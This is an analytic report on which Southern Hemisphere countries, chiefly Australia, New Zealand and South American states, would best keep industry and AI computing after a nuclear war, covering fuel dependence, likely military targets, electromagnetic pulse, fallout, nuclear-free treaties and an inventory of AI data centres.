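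King and Jones took the top 20 countries in ND-GAIN, a University of Notre Dame index of how vulnerable countries are to climate change and how ready they are to adapt. They scored each country from one to five on farmland per person, on isolation from large populations, and on its own energy and manufacturing, for a maximum of 15. New Zealand and Australia scored 13, Ireland 12, and Iceland and the United Kingdom 11. King and Jones then divided each of these five totals by the country's ND-GAIN rank. New Zealand, ranked second, finished with 6.5, Iceland with 1.2, Australia and the United Kingdom with 1.0 each, and Ireland with 0.6.

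New Zealand's huge lead over Australia therefore comes entirely from dividing by ND-GAIN rank. This is an odd method, because moving from second place to first would double a country's result. If King and Jones had divided all 20 totals instead of only the five highest, Norway, which had nine points and ranks first in ND-GAIN, would have beaten New Zealand, and Finland, Denmark and Sweden would have beaten Australia.

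The points involve a lot of judgement. For example, Ireland gets five points for feeding itself with 0.009 square kilometres of farmland per person, while the United States gets four with 0.012. The list includes the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, so it should not be read as a list of refuges from nuclear war. The score for energy and manufacturing is the most useful part for assessing prospects after a nuclear war. Australia gets four points there, and New Zealand gets three because its manufacturing is limited.

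### Counting mentions

For their 2026 review, Jehn and seven co-authors narrowed 3,200 records from a database search to 75 relevant documents, and specialists on the team added another 77. They counted every country that a document named as resilient or vulnerable, along with countries they thought fit the factors it described. Australia came up most often, and it was the only country that the documents themselves named as resilient to all three classes of catastrophe.

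The review warns that these counts illustrate the kinds of places the factors favour and are "not … a definitive ranking". A country may be mentioned often because it would cope well or because people have studied it a lot, and a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand. Matt Boyd, of Boyd and Wilson, co-authored the review.

The review's list of places that would fare better in a nuclear winter relies on overlapping sources. It cites five sources for New Zealand, four for Australia and two for Iceland. One of the Iceland sources, Boyd and Wilson's study, is also the only source for the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Its food figures come from the Rutgers team's model, so if that model is wrong about Australian wheat, several of these apparently separate findings are also wrong.

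### Letting South America in

Boyd and Wilson's ranking covers only islands, so it leaves out Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay. King and Jones's ranking also leaves them out, because none of the four is in the top 20 of the ND-GAIN index. Nobody appears to have scored them on Boyd and Wilson's 13 factors since.

Several Southern Hemisphere countries do well in an index that leaves out politics and economics. It divides the world's land into small cells and scores each from one to six on how well the temperature suits people, potential calorie yield, potential for mining and energy, distance from fresh water, and exposure to natural hazards. The total scores produced 218 clusters of favourable land. The ten largest include the Pampas of Argentina and Uruguay, the Alto Paraná region of Brazil and Paraguay, south-eastern Australia and the South African Highveld. The other six are in the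 United States, China (which has two), France, central Europe, and southern Russia and Ukraine. New Zealand has only a minor cluster on the North Island, and Iceland scores poorly because of its climate and crops.

This map shows where people could rebuild an industrial society, not which states would still have one. It doesn't account for ports, power stations or engineers, and it assumes today's climate. But it suggests that New Zealand's high place in the other rankings is due in large part to good government and isolation, and that researchers who looked only at islands missed some of the best land in the Southern Hemisphere.

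Jehn and his co-authors reach a similar view from the literature. For catastrophes that block sunlight, they rank Australia first, followed by Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand. Argentina and Brazil have more industry than New Zealand and less exposure to volcanoes and tsunamis, but they have high inequality and a history of political instability. Uruguay is very democratic, grows plenty of food and has hydropower that helps keep its grid stable, though its industry is small. Chile has a long coast suitable for seaweed farming, but it has active volcanoes and depends heavily on fishing and trade.

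Average ranks do not reflect how much a country's size matters for industry. Brazil has over 200 million people, while New Zealand has about five million and may have nobody who can repair a particular turbine or make a particular valve. New Zealand often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machinery. Brazil and Argentina also produce and refine oil, and Argentina was one of the countries Australia turned to when it was short of fuel in 2026.

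On industry alone, Brazil and Argentina probably rank above New Zealand and might rival Australia. This ranking is an inference from these scattered facts, and scoring all six countries systematically might change it.

### What would fail first in New Zealand

Researchers have described New Zealand's weak points in more detail than any other country's. Boyd and Wilson think that without trade or much better preparation, it could slide towards an eighteenth-century agricultural economy, even with plenty to eat. They disagree with the philosopher Toby Ord, who had written that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions.

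Diesel is the most urgent problem. New Zealand's only oil refinery closed in 2022, so the country imports all its petrol, diesel and jet fuel already refined. A little under half of these imports come from South Korea and about a third from Singapore, according to *NZ Fuel Situation* (James, 2026), an article on a local news site. Food travels almost entirely by road, the ships between the two main islands burn diesel, and only 1.2% of vehicles were electric when Boyd and Wilson wrote.

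On 8 March 2026 the country had 27.6 days' worth of diesel on land and another 22.3 days' on ships bound for its ports. In a nuclear war some of those ships might arrive, but there would be little reason to expect any more after them. South Korea is an American ally within easy reach of North Korean and Chinese missiles, and its refineries run mostly on crude oil from the Persian Gulf.

If the government rationed diesel to a quarter of normal use, the 27.6 days' worth in stock would last nearly four months. That might be enough to bring in one harvest, depending on the season, but not to get the country through a year. Farmers could turn some vegetable oil into biodiesel, but New Zealand had very little capacity for this in 2022 and was already winding it down.

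Spare parts would run out more slowly and less predictably. The country imports valves, lubricating oil, tyre rubber, electronics and many industrial chemicals, and has few factories that could make substitutes. Boyd and Wilson describe these shortages as slow variables, which change for a long time with little visible effect and then push a system into a different state. A milk-powder plant might run normally for a year and then stop because it lacked one bearing, leaving farmers with nowhere to send their milk.

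Losses can also spread beyond the original damage. Jehn and his co-authors cite Japan in the Second World War, where destroying roughly 30% of industrial capacity cut production by about 80%. Bombing and a trade cut-off are different shocks, but in both, undamaged factories stop because their suppliers have stopped.

Medicines get less attention than they should. The review lists them, along with fuel, as goods that an island quickly runs short of if it doesn't make them. Boyd and Wilson measure health with an index of readiness for disease outbreaks, which is a poor guide to stocks of insulin or antibiotics.

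Fertiliser is probably less urgent than Boyd and Wilson's list of imports implies. According to the review, New Zealand makes its own nitrogen fertiliser, and phosphorus already in the soil might last for years or decades. Spreading fertiliser would still take diesel.

### Australia's bigger margin

Australia has the same weakness, but it also has coal, gas, a wider range of industry and two remaining refineries, at Geelong and Brisbane. Together the refineries cover less than 20% of the country's fuel demand, according to IBTimes Australia's *Australia Fuel Crisis Eases Slightly as Stocks Build*. If they had crude oil and spare parts, Australia could ration fuel and run its farms, mines and food trucks on perhaps a fifth of normal consumption for as long as the refineries kept working.

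There are only two refineries, though, and both are large, complicated plants. A fire at Geelong in April 2026 hit mainly the part that makes petrol. A similar fire in the diesel section would be far more serious if there were no imports to replace the lost fuel.

Australia also needs a lot of diesel to move food and coal, because its wheat belt and mines are far from its cities. It could feed many times its own population, but only if trucks and trains kept running.

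### The 2026 fuel shortage

The fuel shortage of 2026 was a mild, partial test of all this. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and tanker traffic largely stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's traded oil. Australia and New Zealand buy little oil directly from the Gulf, but both buy fuel from Asian refineries that buy a lot of Gulf oil.

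By late March 2026 Australia had about 39 days of petrol and 30 days of diesel, according to IBTimes Australia's *Australia's Fuel Crisis in 2026* (2026). The government halved fuel tax, allowed dirtier fuel to be sold, released part of its emergency stocks and set up a A$7.5 billion facility for buying and storing fuel and fertiliser. At the peak of the shortage in early April, several hundred service stations, mostly in the countryside, had no diesel. Some farmers guarded their tanks at night against thieves. By late April about 120 of 8,000 stations had no diesel. The government considered rationing at the pump but stayed at the second of four levels in its fuel security plan.

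The shortage had not ended by 31 October. Australia then had 34 days of diesel in stock, three more than a week earlier, and 43 fuel ships were on their way, according to Xinhua's *Australia's diesel stocks rise to 34 days amid global supply disruptions* (2026). The energy minister was also responding to reports that four tankers had exploded in the strait.

New Zealand had less visible trouble. In May the government revised its four-phase plan for fuel shortages (New Zealand Government, *Flexibility, adaptability key to Fuel Response Plan*, 2026). In the last phase, emergency services, hospitals, schools and utilities would get all the fuel they needed, food and freight firms would have to follow fuel-saving plans, and the public would face limits at the pump. Ministers thought the country was highly unlikely to reach that phase, and in mid-October they still described supplies as consistent.

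Both governments therefore reacted quickly and competently, which is some evidence that they deserve their high ratings for governance. But they got through by buying fuel elsewhere. Australia sought cargoes from the United States, Mexico, Algeria and several Asian countries, as well as Argentina. After a full nuclear war, many of those sellers would have no refineries or would keep whatever they produced.

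The pattern of shortages is more informative. Diesel gave more trouble than petrol, and the countryside ran short before the cities, within about six weeks and while tankers were still arriving. James reported that South Korea was discussing a ban on fuel exports and that several Asian plants had declared force majeure, which lets a company delay or cancel deliveries without penalty. A nuclear war would give every exporter a much stronger reason to withhold fuel.

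### Refugees

Boyd and Wilson calculate that after a 150 Tg war, Australia could feed about 85 million people beyond its own population, and New Zealand about four million. They also calculate that Indonesia would be unable to feed some 44 million of its people and the Philippines about 61 million. Those shortfalls total 105 million people, more than Australia's surplus could feed, before counting anyone from the rest of Asia.

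No one knows how many people would reach Australia. They would need ships and fuel, and many would be weak from hunger. King and Jones give New Zealand the top score for isolation and Australia one point less, because Australia is closer to large Asian populations. Boyd and Wilson say Australia should plan for invaders as well as refugees.

Some refugees would be engineers, doctors or mechanics, and New Zealand in particular lacks specialists. But a government that was rationing diesel would have to house and feed all the refugees, and might use much of its capacity doing so.

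Australia could also send food to Indonesia, which has spare energy and plenty of factories. Trading Australian wheat for Indonesian goods would suit both countries, but it would require ships, fuel and an Indonesian government that stayed in control. The stability scores give some reason to doubt that the government would.

### Inequality and political stability

Jehn and his co-authors found good government to be the most consistent factor across different catastrophes. They argue that resources are of little use to a state that cannot distribute them or organise people.

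Much of their evidence comes from Covid-19. Among island nations, the more democratic ones kept the virus out more effectively and had fewer deaths. Among other countries, those with lower income inequality had fewer excess deaths and smaller initial falls in GDP. Some historical work on the cold period of about 536 to 556 found that societies with broad political participation and shared authority came through it better.

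It is hard to know how far this would apply after a nuclear war. During the pandemic, cargo ships kept sailing and rich countries borrowed heavily to support their people, and neither would be possible to the same extent. Wealth, trust and low inequality also tend to go together, so it is difficult to tell which of them was responsible. According to the review, societies tend to become more authoritarian during and after crises, so a country's political score before the war may not describe its government two years later.

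For South America this is the main reason for doubt. If Brazilians had to live on crops now grown for animal feed, the government would have to take those crops from exporters and get them to poor households in the cities. A divided government might fail at that even if the silos were full. Uruguay looks much safer and Argentina's record is worse, but both score low on resilience in the World Risk Poll, an international survey.

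Shortages can cause political trouble in Australia too. The 2026 shortage caused panic buying, and One Nation, a right-wing populist party, polled strongly in some states while fuel and grocery prices rose. These were ordinary political reactions to a fairly small shock, and a shortage that lasted for years would put the country under much greater strain.

### Preparations so far

In 2022 Boyd and Wilson proposed preparations for New Zealand, which they presented as ideas and not yet as recommendations. They suggested that the government include nuclear winter and the loss of trade in a public risk assessment, since its risk register was classified at the time, and repeat a 1987 study of how nuclear war would affect the country. They also suggested stocks of cold-resistant seed and critical spare parts, farm machinery that runs on biodiesel or electricity, a fuel rationing plan, a return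 to oil refining, and ships for trade with Australia and other neighbours.

Four years later, the clearest progress is on fuel, prompted by the crisis in the Gulf. New Zealand now has its rationing plan and has matched its fuel standards to Australia's, so that each can more easily buy from the same suppliers. The government has also extended its strategic diesel reserve, at the old Marsden Point refinery site, to August 2027. The tanks hold about 90 million litres, roughly nine days of normal use, according to the New Zealand Government's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026).

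Australia has larger plans. IBTimes Australia's *Australia Braces for Deepening Fuel Crisis* (2026) describes a A$14.8 billion budget package and public reserves for 1 billion litres of diesel and aviation fuel. In late October Australia was expecting 3.1 billion litres of fuel over four weeks, so the full reserve would replace only about nine days of deliveries. The government has also discussed building a new refinery for about A$10 billion, which would take years.

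These reserves are far too small for a loss of trade lasting a year or more. At a quarter of normal consumption, New Zealand would burn roughly 900 million litres of diesel in a year, equal to about 91 days of normal use. The new reserve and the commercial stocks of March 2026 together come to about 370 million litres.

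## Would the best-placed states be attacked?

Diesel reserves and wheat surpluses would help Australia only if the war left its cities and ports standing. That is less certain for Australia than for the other southern candidates, because an enemy would have reasons to attack it: it is a close military ally of the United States and hosts some of the equipment US forces would use in the war. The same alliance gives Australia better AI hardware before a war, because it makes American technology companies more willing to build AI data centres there.

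### The military sites in Australia

Analysts name Pine Gap as a target more often than any other site. Australia and the United States jointly run the base, which is about 20 km from Alice Springs in central Australia. Desmond Ball, a strategic analyst at the Australian National University, told the Joint Standing Committee on Treaties (*Official Committee Hansard*, 1999) that it controls satellites parked 36,000 km above the equator, which pick up radar emissions, microwave communications and the data that missiles transmit during test flights. Pine Gap has since also taken over the work of a closed base at Nurrungar in South Australia, relaying data from satellites that detect the heat of missile launches and give the United States its first warning of an attack.

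North West Cape, on the coast of Western Australia, has a very low frequency transmitter that can reach submerged submarines, which made it an obvious target during the Cold War. It became less important in the 1980s, when American missile submarines got longer-range missiles and could patrol elsewhere. The United States has since expanded its work there, including space surveillance, but Tanter (2013), in *Possibilities and effects of a nuclear missile attack on Pine Gap*, doubts that a nuclear-armed enemy would now give it high priority.

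Up to four American attack submarines and one British one are due to start operating in rotation from HMAS Stirling, a submarine base near Perth, in 2027. The US Navy could use the base if Chinese missiles knocked out Guam, according to Hindustan Times' *The U.S. Navy's new insurance policy*. China would have a strong incentive to strike the base early, because submarines are easier to hit at a pier than at sea, where they are hard to find.

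In the north, Australia and the United States agreed to expand the Tindal air base, about 300 km south of Darwin, so that up to six American bombers could fly combat missions from there. The Australian's *Is the US still Australia's best bet?* points out that those bombers could attack Chinese missile silos and early-warning radars even without nuclear weapons, which would make Tindal an important target.

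### Would anyone strike them?

Australian officials have thought for decades that Australia would be attacked in a nuclear war. In 1980 two intelligence agencies told the Fraser government that both superpowers might spare the facilities at Pine Gap, Nurrungar and North West Cape early in a war, while they still hoped to contain it. The agencies judged that attacks on all three "would probably occur" if the war escalated. The government kept their assessment secret until 2012. Kim Beazley, a former defence minister, said in 1997 that ministers had accepted that the facilities were probably targets.

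Tanter overstates slightly in writing that no government in office ever admitted this publicly. In 1984 Prime Minister Bob Hawke told Parliament that hosting the facilities brought "some degree of added risk of nuclear attack", as quoted in Papers Past's *Aust. quiet on ‘nuclear casualty’*.

The main argument against an early strike on Pine Gap is that it could provoke the attack the attacker fears. A government that suddenly loses its warning satellites may assume that missiles are on the way and launch its own. This reason for restraint would weaken once many warheads were in the air. Pine Gap is therefore most likely to be hit in a war in which the northern AI powers wreck each other.

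The risk also depends on the attacker. Tanter thinks a nuclear strike on Pine Gap is much more likely in a war with Russia than in a war with China, because Russia has plenty of suitable missiles and China has had few to spare. That difference is shrinking. Lowy Institute's *Understanding the Chinese military threat to Australia* reports that China is expected to triple its nuclear arsenal by 2035.

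China may not need nuclear weapons to destroy bases in Australia. Older long-range missiles were too inaccurate to do this without a nuclear warhead. The Strategist's *Beijing’s new missile threat to Australia* (2026) argues that the DF-27, a missile that can carry accurate conventional warheads, now lets China hit anywhere in Australia without using nuclear weapons. The Lowy Institute, however, finds no conclusive public evidence that China has fielded a missile able to reach the whole continent from the Chinese mainland, though the DF-27 may be in service. If The Strategist is right, an attack on Australia is more likely, but it would be much less destructive than a nuclear one.

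The Lowy Institute regards other threats as more immediate. China can already attack shipping in the straits of Indonesia and cut undersea cables. Either would hurt Australia's AI capacity even if no missile hit the country, since new chips arrive by ship or air and many Australians use models that run overseas.

### What a strike would do to the rest of the country

In 1983 Ball published the best-known estimate of what a nuclear attack on Pine Gap would do. He assumed a one-megaton warhead exploding about 3,000 metres above the base. The base's buildings are not hardened, so a blast pressure of 5 pounds per square inch would disable it. In Alice Springs the pressure would be below 1 pound per square inch, which breaks windows but leaves most houses undamaged. Ball expected no blast deaths in the town.

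Two years later a group of doctors in the Northern Territory used Ball's figures and added local detail. They expected anything flammable within 10 km to catch fire. They also considered an explosion at ground level, which sucks up soil and makes it radioactive, and estimated that everybody in Alice Springs would die within a day if the wind blew towards the town. According to the 1980 official assessment, quoted by the Alice Springs News, air bursts were more likely because they do more damage to unhardened buildings. Air bursts produce little local fallout.

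Alice Springs has grown since then. In Pearls and Irritations' *Dangerous liaisons*, Tanter notes that more than 2,300 people live south of the ridge that would shield the town centre, and that the prison and the airport are within 10 km of the base. He no longer finds Ball's estimate of no blast deaths plausible.

Distance matters more than these details for Australia's industrial survival. Adelaide is about 1,300 km from Pine Gap, and Sydney is about 2,000 km away. A single warhead in central Australia would be a disaster for Alice Springs but do no blast damage to any large city.

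Stirling is much more worrying because it is only about 35 km from the centre of Perth, a city of over two million people. Ball's figures suggest the city centre would escape heavy blast damage from one accurate one-megaton air burst, but the southern suburbs are closer. A burst at ground or water level could spread fallout across the city if the wind blew that way, and wrecked submarines could leak radioactive material.

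An attack limited to the bases would leave the south-east, where most Australians live, physically intact. The damage would be far worse if an enemy also attacked cities. Paul Dibb, a former deputy secretary of defence, wrote in 2005 that officials had judged that missiles from one Soviet site in Siberia could kill a million people in Sydney immediately and another 750,000 through radiation. That judgement does not show that Soviet planners intended such an attack.

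### Data centres as targets

Strategic writing about attacks on AI facilities mostly concerns the period before a war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes sabotage that starts with spying and covert interference and can escalate to physical strikes on data centres. It also suggests building large data centres far from cities, much as the superpowers put missile silos in thinly populated areas, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

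This argument applies only to projects that a rival finds threatening. A Sydney data centre that runs software for banks would pose little threat, but a huge Australian site that trained an American company's best models might. If China were trying to slow American AI by force, it would have little reason to attack that company's buildings in Texas but spare those in New South Wales. This is an inference from the general argument, which its proponents did not apply to Australia.

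In a full nuclear war, most data centres would be lower-priority targets than silos, submarine bases and command posts. But they are easy to disable by cutting off their electricity, because they would stop once their backup fuel ran out. The Lowy Institute's examples of what China might attack in Australia include ports, bridges, government buildings and the energy network, but not data centres.

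If governments believed that Australia would lead AI development after a nuclear war, one that was losing might attack Australia to prevent this. The better a refuge's AI prospects look before a war, the stronger this motive becomes. The work on Australian targets is about the country's use to the United States during the fighting, so it can't be used to estimate how strong the motive would be.

### Electromagnetic pulse

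A nuclear explosion more than about 30 km above the ground causes little or no blast damage below, but it can disable electrical equipment over a huge area. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, and as the electrons turn together they give off an intense radio pulse that lasts less than a millionth of a second. Wires and antennas pick up the pulse, and the sudden voltage can destroy the electronics connected to them.

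Over the next few minutes, the explosion also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long power lines and can overheat the large transformers that a grid depends on. A data centre might therefore have no power even if its building and power equipment shielded its chips.

In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific, and the electromagnetic pulse knocked out some streetlights in Honolulu, about 1,400 km away. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan the same year damaged power and telephone lines. Nobody has exposed a modern grid to such a pulse, and specialists disagree about whether it would cause a temporary regional blackout or damage lasting months or years.

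They agree much better about how far it would reach. The first pulse travels in straight lines, so it affects only places from which the explosion would be above the horizon:

distance along the ground = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

Here R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, h is the height of the explosion, and the angle is in radians. The pulse from a burst at 100 km reaches about 1,100 km in every direction, and the pulse from one at 400 km reaches about 2,200 km. A weapon exploded 400 km above Kansas would cover nearly all of the mainland United States and stop well short of South America. Darwin is about 5,000 km from central China, so an explosion above central China would have to be about 2,600 km up to reach it. The pulse would then be far weaker because it would be spread over such a large area.

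The south would still suffer some damage from northern explosions, because electrons from a high-altitude burst can stay trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and damage satellites that every country uses. A high-altitude nuclear test in 1962 crippled several satellites this way.

A burst over the region would be far more dangerous. *Nuclear War Impacts on Distant, Non-Combatant Countries* (Green, 2024) summarises a New Zealand study of 1986–87 that included the possibility of one high-altitude explosion covering much of Australia and all of New Zealand. Sydney and Auckland are a little over 2,100 km apart, so a burst 400 km above the Tasman Sea between them would reach both, as well as Melbourne, Brisbane and the rest of New Zealand. One such burst might do more harm to Australian AI than the destruction of Pine Gap, and New Zealand could lose its grid in an attack aimed at Australia.

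### Fallout

Fallout is less of a danger to these countries than the public fears. The heavy particles come down within two days, fairly near the explosion, and most of the lighter ones stay in the hemisphere where they started. Green estimates that about 13% of all fallout circles the globe, and only about 2% of that, or roughly a quarter of one per cent of the total, would reach New Zealand. Yet in the survey for the New Zealand study, 46% of respondents expected fallout to be the worst consequence of a nuclear war.

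If three megatons exploded in Australia, radioactive iodine might cause about 650 more fatal cancers in New Zealand over several decades, or far fewer if people took precautions for the first two or three months. The 1980 assessment found that a war confined to the Northern Hemisphere would at worst raise radiation in Australia to about 50% above its natural level. Neither effect would prevent a country from running its industry.

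### New Zealand, South America and Iceland

New Zealand has fewer targets than Australia. In the 1980s its government barred ships that might carry nuclear weapons, and the United States responded by suspending its promise to defend the country. New Zealand remains in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and has a signals station at Waihopai. Rockets from its commercial launch site at Māhia have put American intelligence satellites into orbit. An enemy might want to disable either place, but neither is nearly as valuable to the United States as Pine Gap.

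Jehn and his co-authors treat an alliance with a nuclear power as making a state more likely to be attacked, but the South American cases suggest that hosting military facilities matters more than belonging to a treaty. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay all belong to the Rio Treaty of 1947, under which an armed attack on the United States or any other member counts as an attack on all. None hosts an American base comparable to Pine Gap or Stirling in Australia, so an enemy would gain little by hitting them. Argentina does host a Chinese-run space station in Patagonia, which American officials suspect has military uses. The station is far from Buenos Aires, and the United States would have easier ways to shut it down than a nuclear strike. Brazil, Chile and Uruguay therefore look safer from attack than Australia, and Argentina probably is too.

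Iceland is the most exposed to attack of the smaller candidates. It has no army, but it belongs to NATO, and American aircraft fly from the air base at Keflavík to hunt Russian submarines passing between Greenland and Britain. The country's main international airport is also at Keflavík, and one of its main data-centre sites is on former base land. Most Icelanders live in or near Reykjavík, within about 40 km of the airport. A single large warhead could therefore destroy Iceland's air link to the world and much of its computing capacity.

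### What the nuclear-weapon-free zones promise

Treaties ban nuclear weapons from almost all the land in the Southern Hemisphere. The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967) covers Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Treaty of Rarotonga (1985) covers the South Pacific, including Australia and New Zealand. Members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons or host another state's. In separate protocols, nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members.

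All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have ratified that promise for Latin America. Russia, China, Britain and France have also ratified it for the South Pacific, but the United States has only signed it. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not made the promise under either treaty.

The promises have gaps that matter most for Australia. They do not cover conventional attacks. The Treaty of Rarotonga lets each member decide whether to admit visiting ships and aircraft that may carry nuclear weapons, and it does not prohibit bases like Pine Gap. Some nuclear powers also attached conditions. Britain, for example, does not consider itself bound if a member attacks it in alliance with a nuclear-armed state. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in 2024, treats aggression by a non-nuclear state that has a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both. China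 says it will never use nuclear weapons first, or against any non-nuclear state, but nobody could enforce that promise once a war had begun.

The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is stricter, because it bans members from helping anyone with nuclear-weapons activities. New Zealand, Chile and Uruguay have joined, but Australia has not. If Australia joined, it would probably have to give up its part in Pine Gap. That would remove the country's most likely nuclear target, but Australia might also lose some of the American goodwill that helps it get AI hardware.

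## How much AI hardware do these states have, and who controls it?

By the end of November 2026, developers had proposed several gigawatts of AI data centres in Australia but had finished very little of that capacity. The other less-affected states have fewer projects, and public counts of the AI chips they hold are rare.

### Megawatts and chips

Most data centres do ordinary work, such as storing bank records, hosting websites and running company software, on general-purpose processors that are much too slow to serve a large AI model to many users. Only some hold the specialised chips that AI needs. Under its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI measures AI sites by counting those chips and leaving out all other computing on the campus.

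Companies describe both kinds of data centre by their power capacity. IT power is the electricity the computers can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads, and anyone who knows the type of chip can convert it into a rough chip count. At the best-documented AI site in Australia, 41 MW of IT power runs chips equivalent to about 46,000 H100s, or roughly 1,100 per megawatt.

Australia's data centres have a combined capacity of about 1.6 GW. If they were filled with the same chips, they would hold 1.8 million H100-equivalents, about 9% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The real number must be far lower, because most of that capacity is used for ordinary computing rather than AI.

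### One working site and several plans

The documented site is in Melbourne, and its chips belong to the Australian company Firmus. Epoch AI's *Southgate Melbourne* (2026) puts 18,400 of Nvidia's GB300 chips there, each equal to about two and a half H100s, and estimates the cost at US$1.6 billion. The estimate combines Firmus's announcements with satellite pictures, which showed 30 cooling units on the roof in October 2025 and 53 by May 2026. The 53 units were more than the announced chips need, but the building did not look quite finished, so Epoch AI allowed three more months and assumed that it opened around 9 August.

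The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity* supports that date, since in early September it listed an Australian site among Firmus's operating AI data centres. The spare cooling may mean that Firmus has installed more chips than it has disclosed, or soon will. The site is very new, since in June the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still named Australia, Italy and South Korea among the American allies with no major AI site publicly known to be operating.

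Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out AI chips from their Australian data centres, but they don't publish how many. If, for illustration, a tenth of the national 1.6 GW went to AI at the Melbourne site's density, it would power about 180,000 H100-equivalents, roughly four times the Melbourne total. The public supercomputers Gadi, in Canberra, and Setonix, in Perth, each have hundreds of suitable chips, most of them older and slower.

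Of the larger projects, OpenAI's is the furthest along. iTnews' *NEXTDC to build AI campus and GPU "supercluster" in Sydney* describes a 550 MW site at Eastern Creek, in western Sydney, with the first phase due in the second half of 2027. NEXTDC, the largest data-centre company on the Australian stock exchange, will build and run it. *Market Concerns Eclipse NextDC's Growth Outlook* (Ecuyer, 2026) reports that the A$7 billion site was under construction by March 2026. The finished campus would be more than four times as large as all the capacity NEXTDC had previously activated, which totalled 120 MW. Investors wanted the company to find a partner to share the debt.

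In September 2026 Nvidia said it was working with Australian companies towards up to 2 GW of AI capacity by 2027 (Khanna and Chen, Reuters). techAU, an Australian technology site, names eight partners and describes the goal as more land, power and "powered-shell" capacity. A powered shell is a finished building with electricity but no computers, so the partners could reach the target without having 2 GW of chips running. techAU puts the cost of building and equipping 2 GW at A$70 billion to more than A$100 billion.

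The target also overlaps with the other projects, so adding them together would count some of them twice. Firmus, NEXTDC, IREN and Sharon AI are all partners. IREN plans an 800 MW campus at Bundey in South Australia, and Sharon AI wants to install up to 68,000 Nvidia chips. DCD's *GreenSquare launches first phase of data center campus in Sydney, Australia* reports that Sharon AI is taking space at a former IBM site, where it can put some of the chips.

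The industry's forecast implies slower growth than Nvidia's target. Boursorama's *Un État australien suspend la demande d'autorisation d'Anthropic* reports that Data Centres Australia, a lobby group, expects 3.9 GW of data-centre capacity of every kind by 2030, with 97 facilities added to the present 163. Nvidia's plan would deliver most of that increase in little more than a year. Both figures come from organisations that want a lot of building, and the slower growth seems more believable.

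### Western Downs

The largest proposal is a data centre campus on the site of a cattle feedlot about 250 km west of Brisbane. Zerra DC, a Singaporean developer, wants to construct four buildings there, each with 360 MW of IT power, for a total of 1.44 GW. With cooling, the campus would draw about 2.16 GW from the grid at peak, according to techAU (2026). Anthropic signed a lease for the first stage in September 2026 and hopes to start using it in 2027. It intends to run its Claude models there and keep training them elsewhere.

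On 25 November the national environment regulator decided that the project needed no further federal assessment, according to Sean (2026), in *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next*. On 27 November Queensland's deputy premier ordered the local council to hold its decision for 60 business days, which pushes it into 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027*, adds that the state is writing rules that would move such approvals from councils to the state government and require developers to show local support.

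That test may be hard to pass. The Queenslander's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026) reports that a petition against the campus has almost 25,000 signatures. The developer and Anthropic welcomed the pause and said they were confident of working with the state. When Anthropic signed the lease, the deal also needed clearance from the Foreign Investment Review Board, which screens foreign purchases and leases. The property company Goodman dropped an A$1.2 billion data centre in Sydney after local opposition, and NEXTDC has delayed a project in Melbourne.

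### The inventory

The last column of the table gives the date of the latest evidence for each entry. For some countries, that evidence is more than a year old. "All" means data centres of every kind, and "AI" means sites for AI chips.

| Country | Site or stock | Kind | Size | Stage | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 163 data centres | All | 1.6 GW | Operating | Nov 2026 |
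| Australia | Firmus, Melbourne | AI | 41 MW; 46,000 H100-equivalents | Operating (estimate) | Aug–Sep 2026 |
| Australia | OpenAI and NEXTDC, Sydney | AI | 550 MW | Under construction | Mar 2026 |
| Australia | Nvidia and eight partners | AI | Up to 2 GW, overlapping other rows | Announced | Sep 2026 |
| Australia | Western Downs, with Anthropic as tenant | AI | 1.44 GW | Awaiting approval | Nov 2026 |
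| Australia and New Zealand | CDC Data Centres | All | 550 MW, plus 800 MW | Operating, and under construction | Sep 2026 |
| New Zealand | Microsoft and Amazon, Auckland | All | Undisclosed | Operating | 2024 and 2025 |
| New Zealand | Datagrid, Southland | AI | About 280 MW | Announced | 2025 |
| Brazil | Campinas | All | 316 MW | Operating | First half of 2026 |
| Brazil | Two gigawatt-scale sites | AI | 1.5 GW and 1 GW | Announced | 2026 |
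| Argentina | OpenAI and Sur Energy, Patagonia | AI | Up to 500 MW | Letter of intent | Oct 2025 |
| Chile | Google and Microsoft, Santiago | All | Undisclosed | Operating | 2025 |
| Uruguay | Google, Canelones | All | Undisclosed | Under construction | 2024 |
| South Africa | Cassava | AI | 3,000 Nvidia chips | Announced | 2025 |
| Indonesia | Microsoft and Amazon, Jakarta area | All | Undisclosed | Operating | 2025 |
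| Iceland | Nscale, at Verne's Keflavík campus | AI | 15 MW; 4,600 chips | Announced, with delivery due during 2026 | Oct 2025 |

A gap in this table usually means that no owner has published a number. Epoch AI's map of AI data centres focuses on the largest sites, and smaller ones are harder to trace. In March 2026 the map covered 5.2 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's stock of AI chips. Some of the rest could be in São Paulo or Auckland.

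Brazil has the most data centres in South America. Campinas, a university city about 100 km from São Paulo, has 316 MW of general capacity, only 1% of it vacant, according to The Brazilian Report's *Latin America's AI infrastructure is mostly Brazilian*. The two announced AI sites appear in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of where the world's AI chips will be. Unusually for the region, Brazil's federally controlled oil company, Petrobras, also runs several supercomputers with Nvidia chips to search for oil under the seabed. They are small by the standards of AI companies, but the state could easily put them to other uses.

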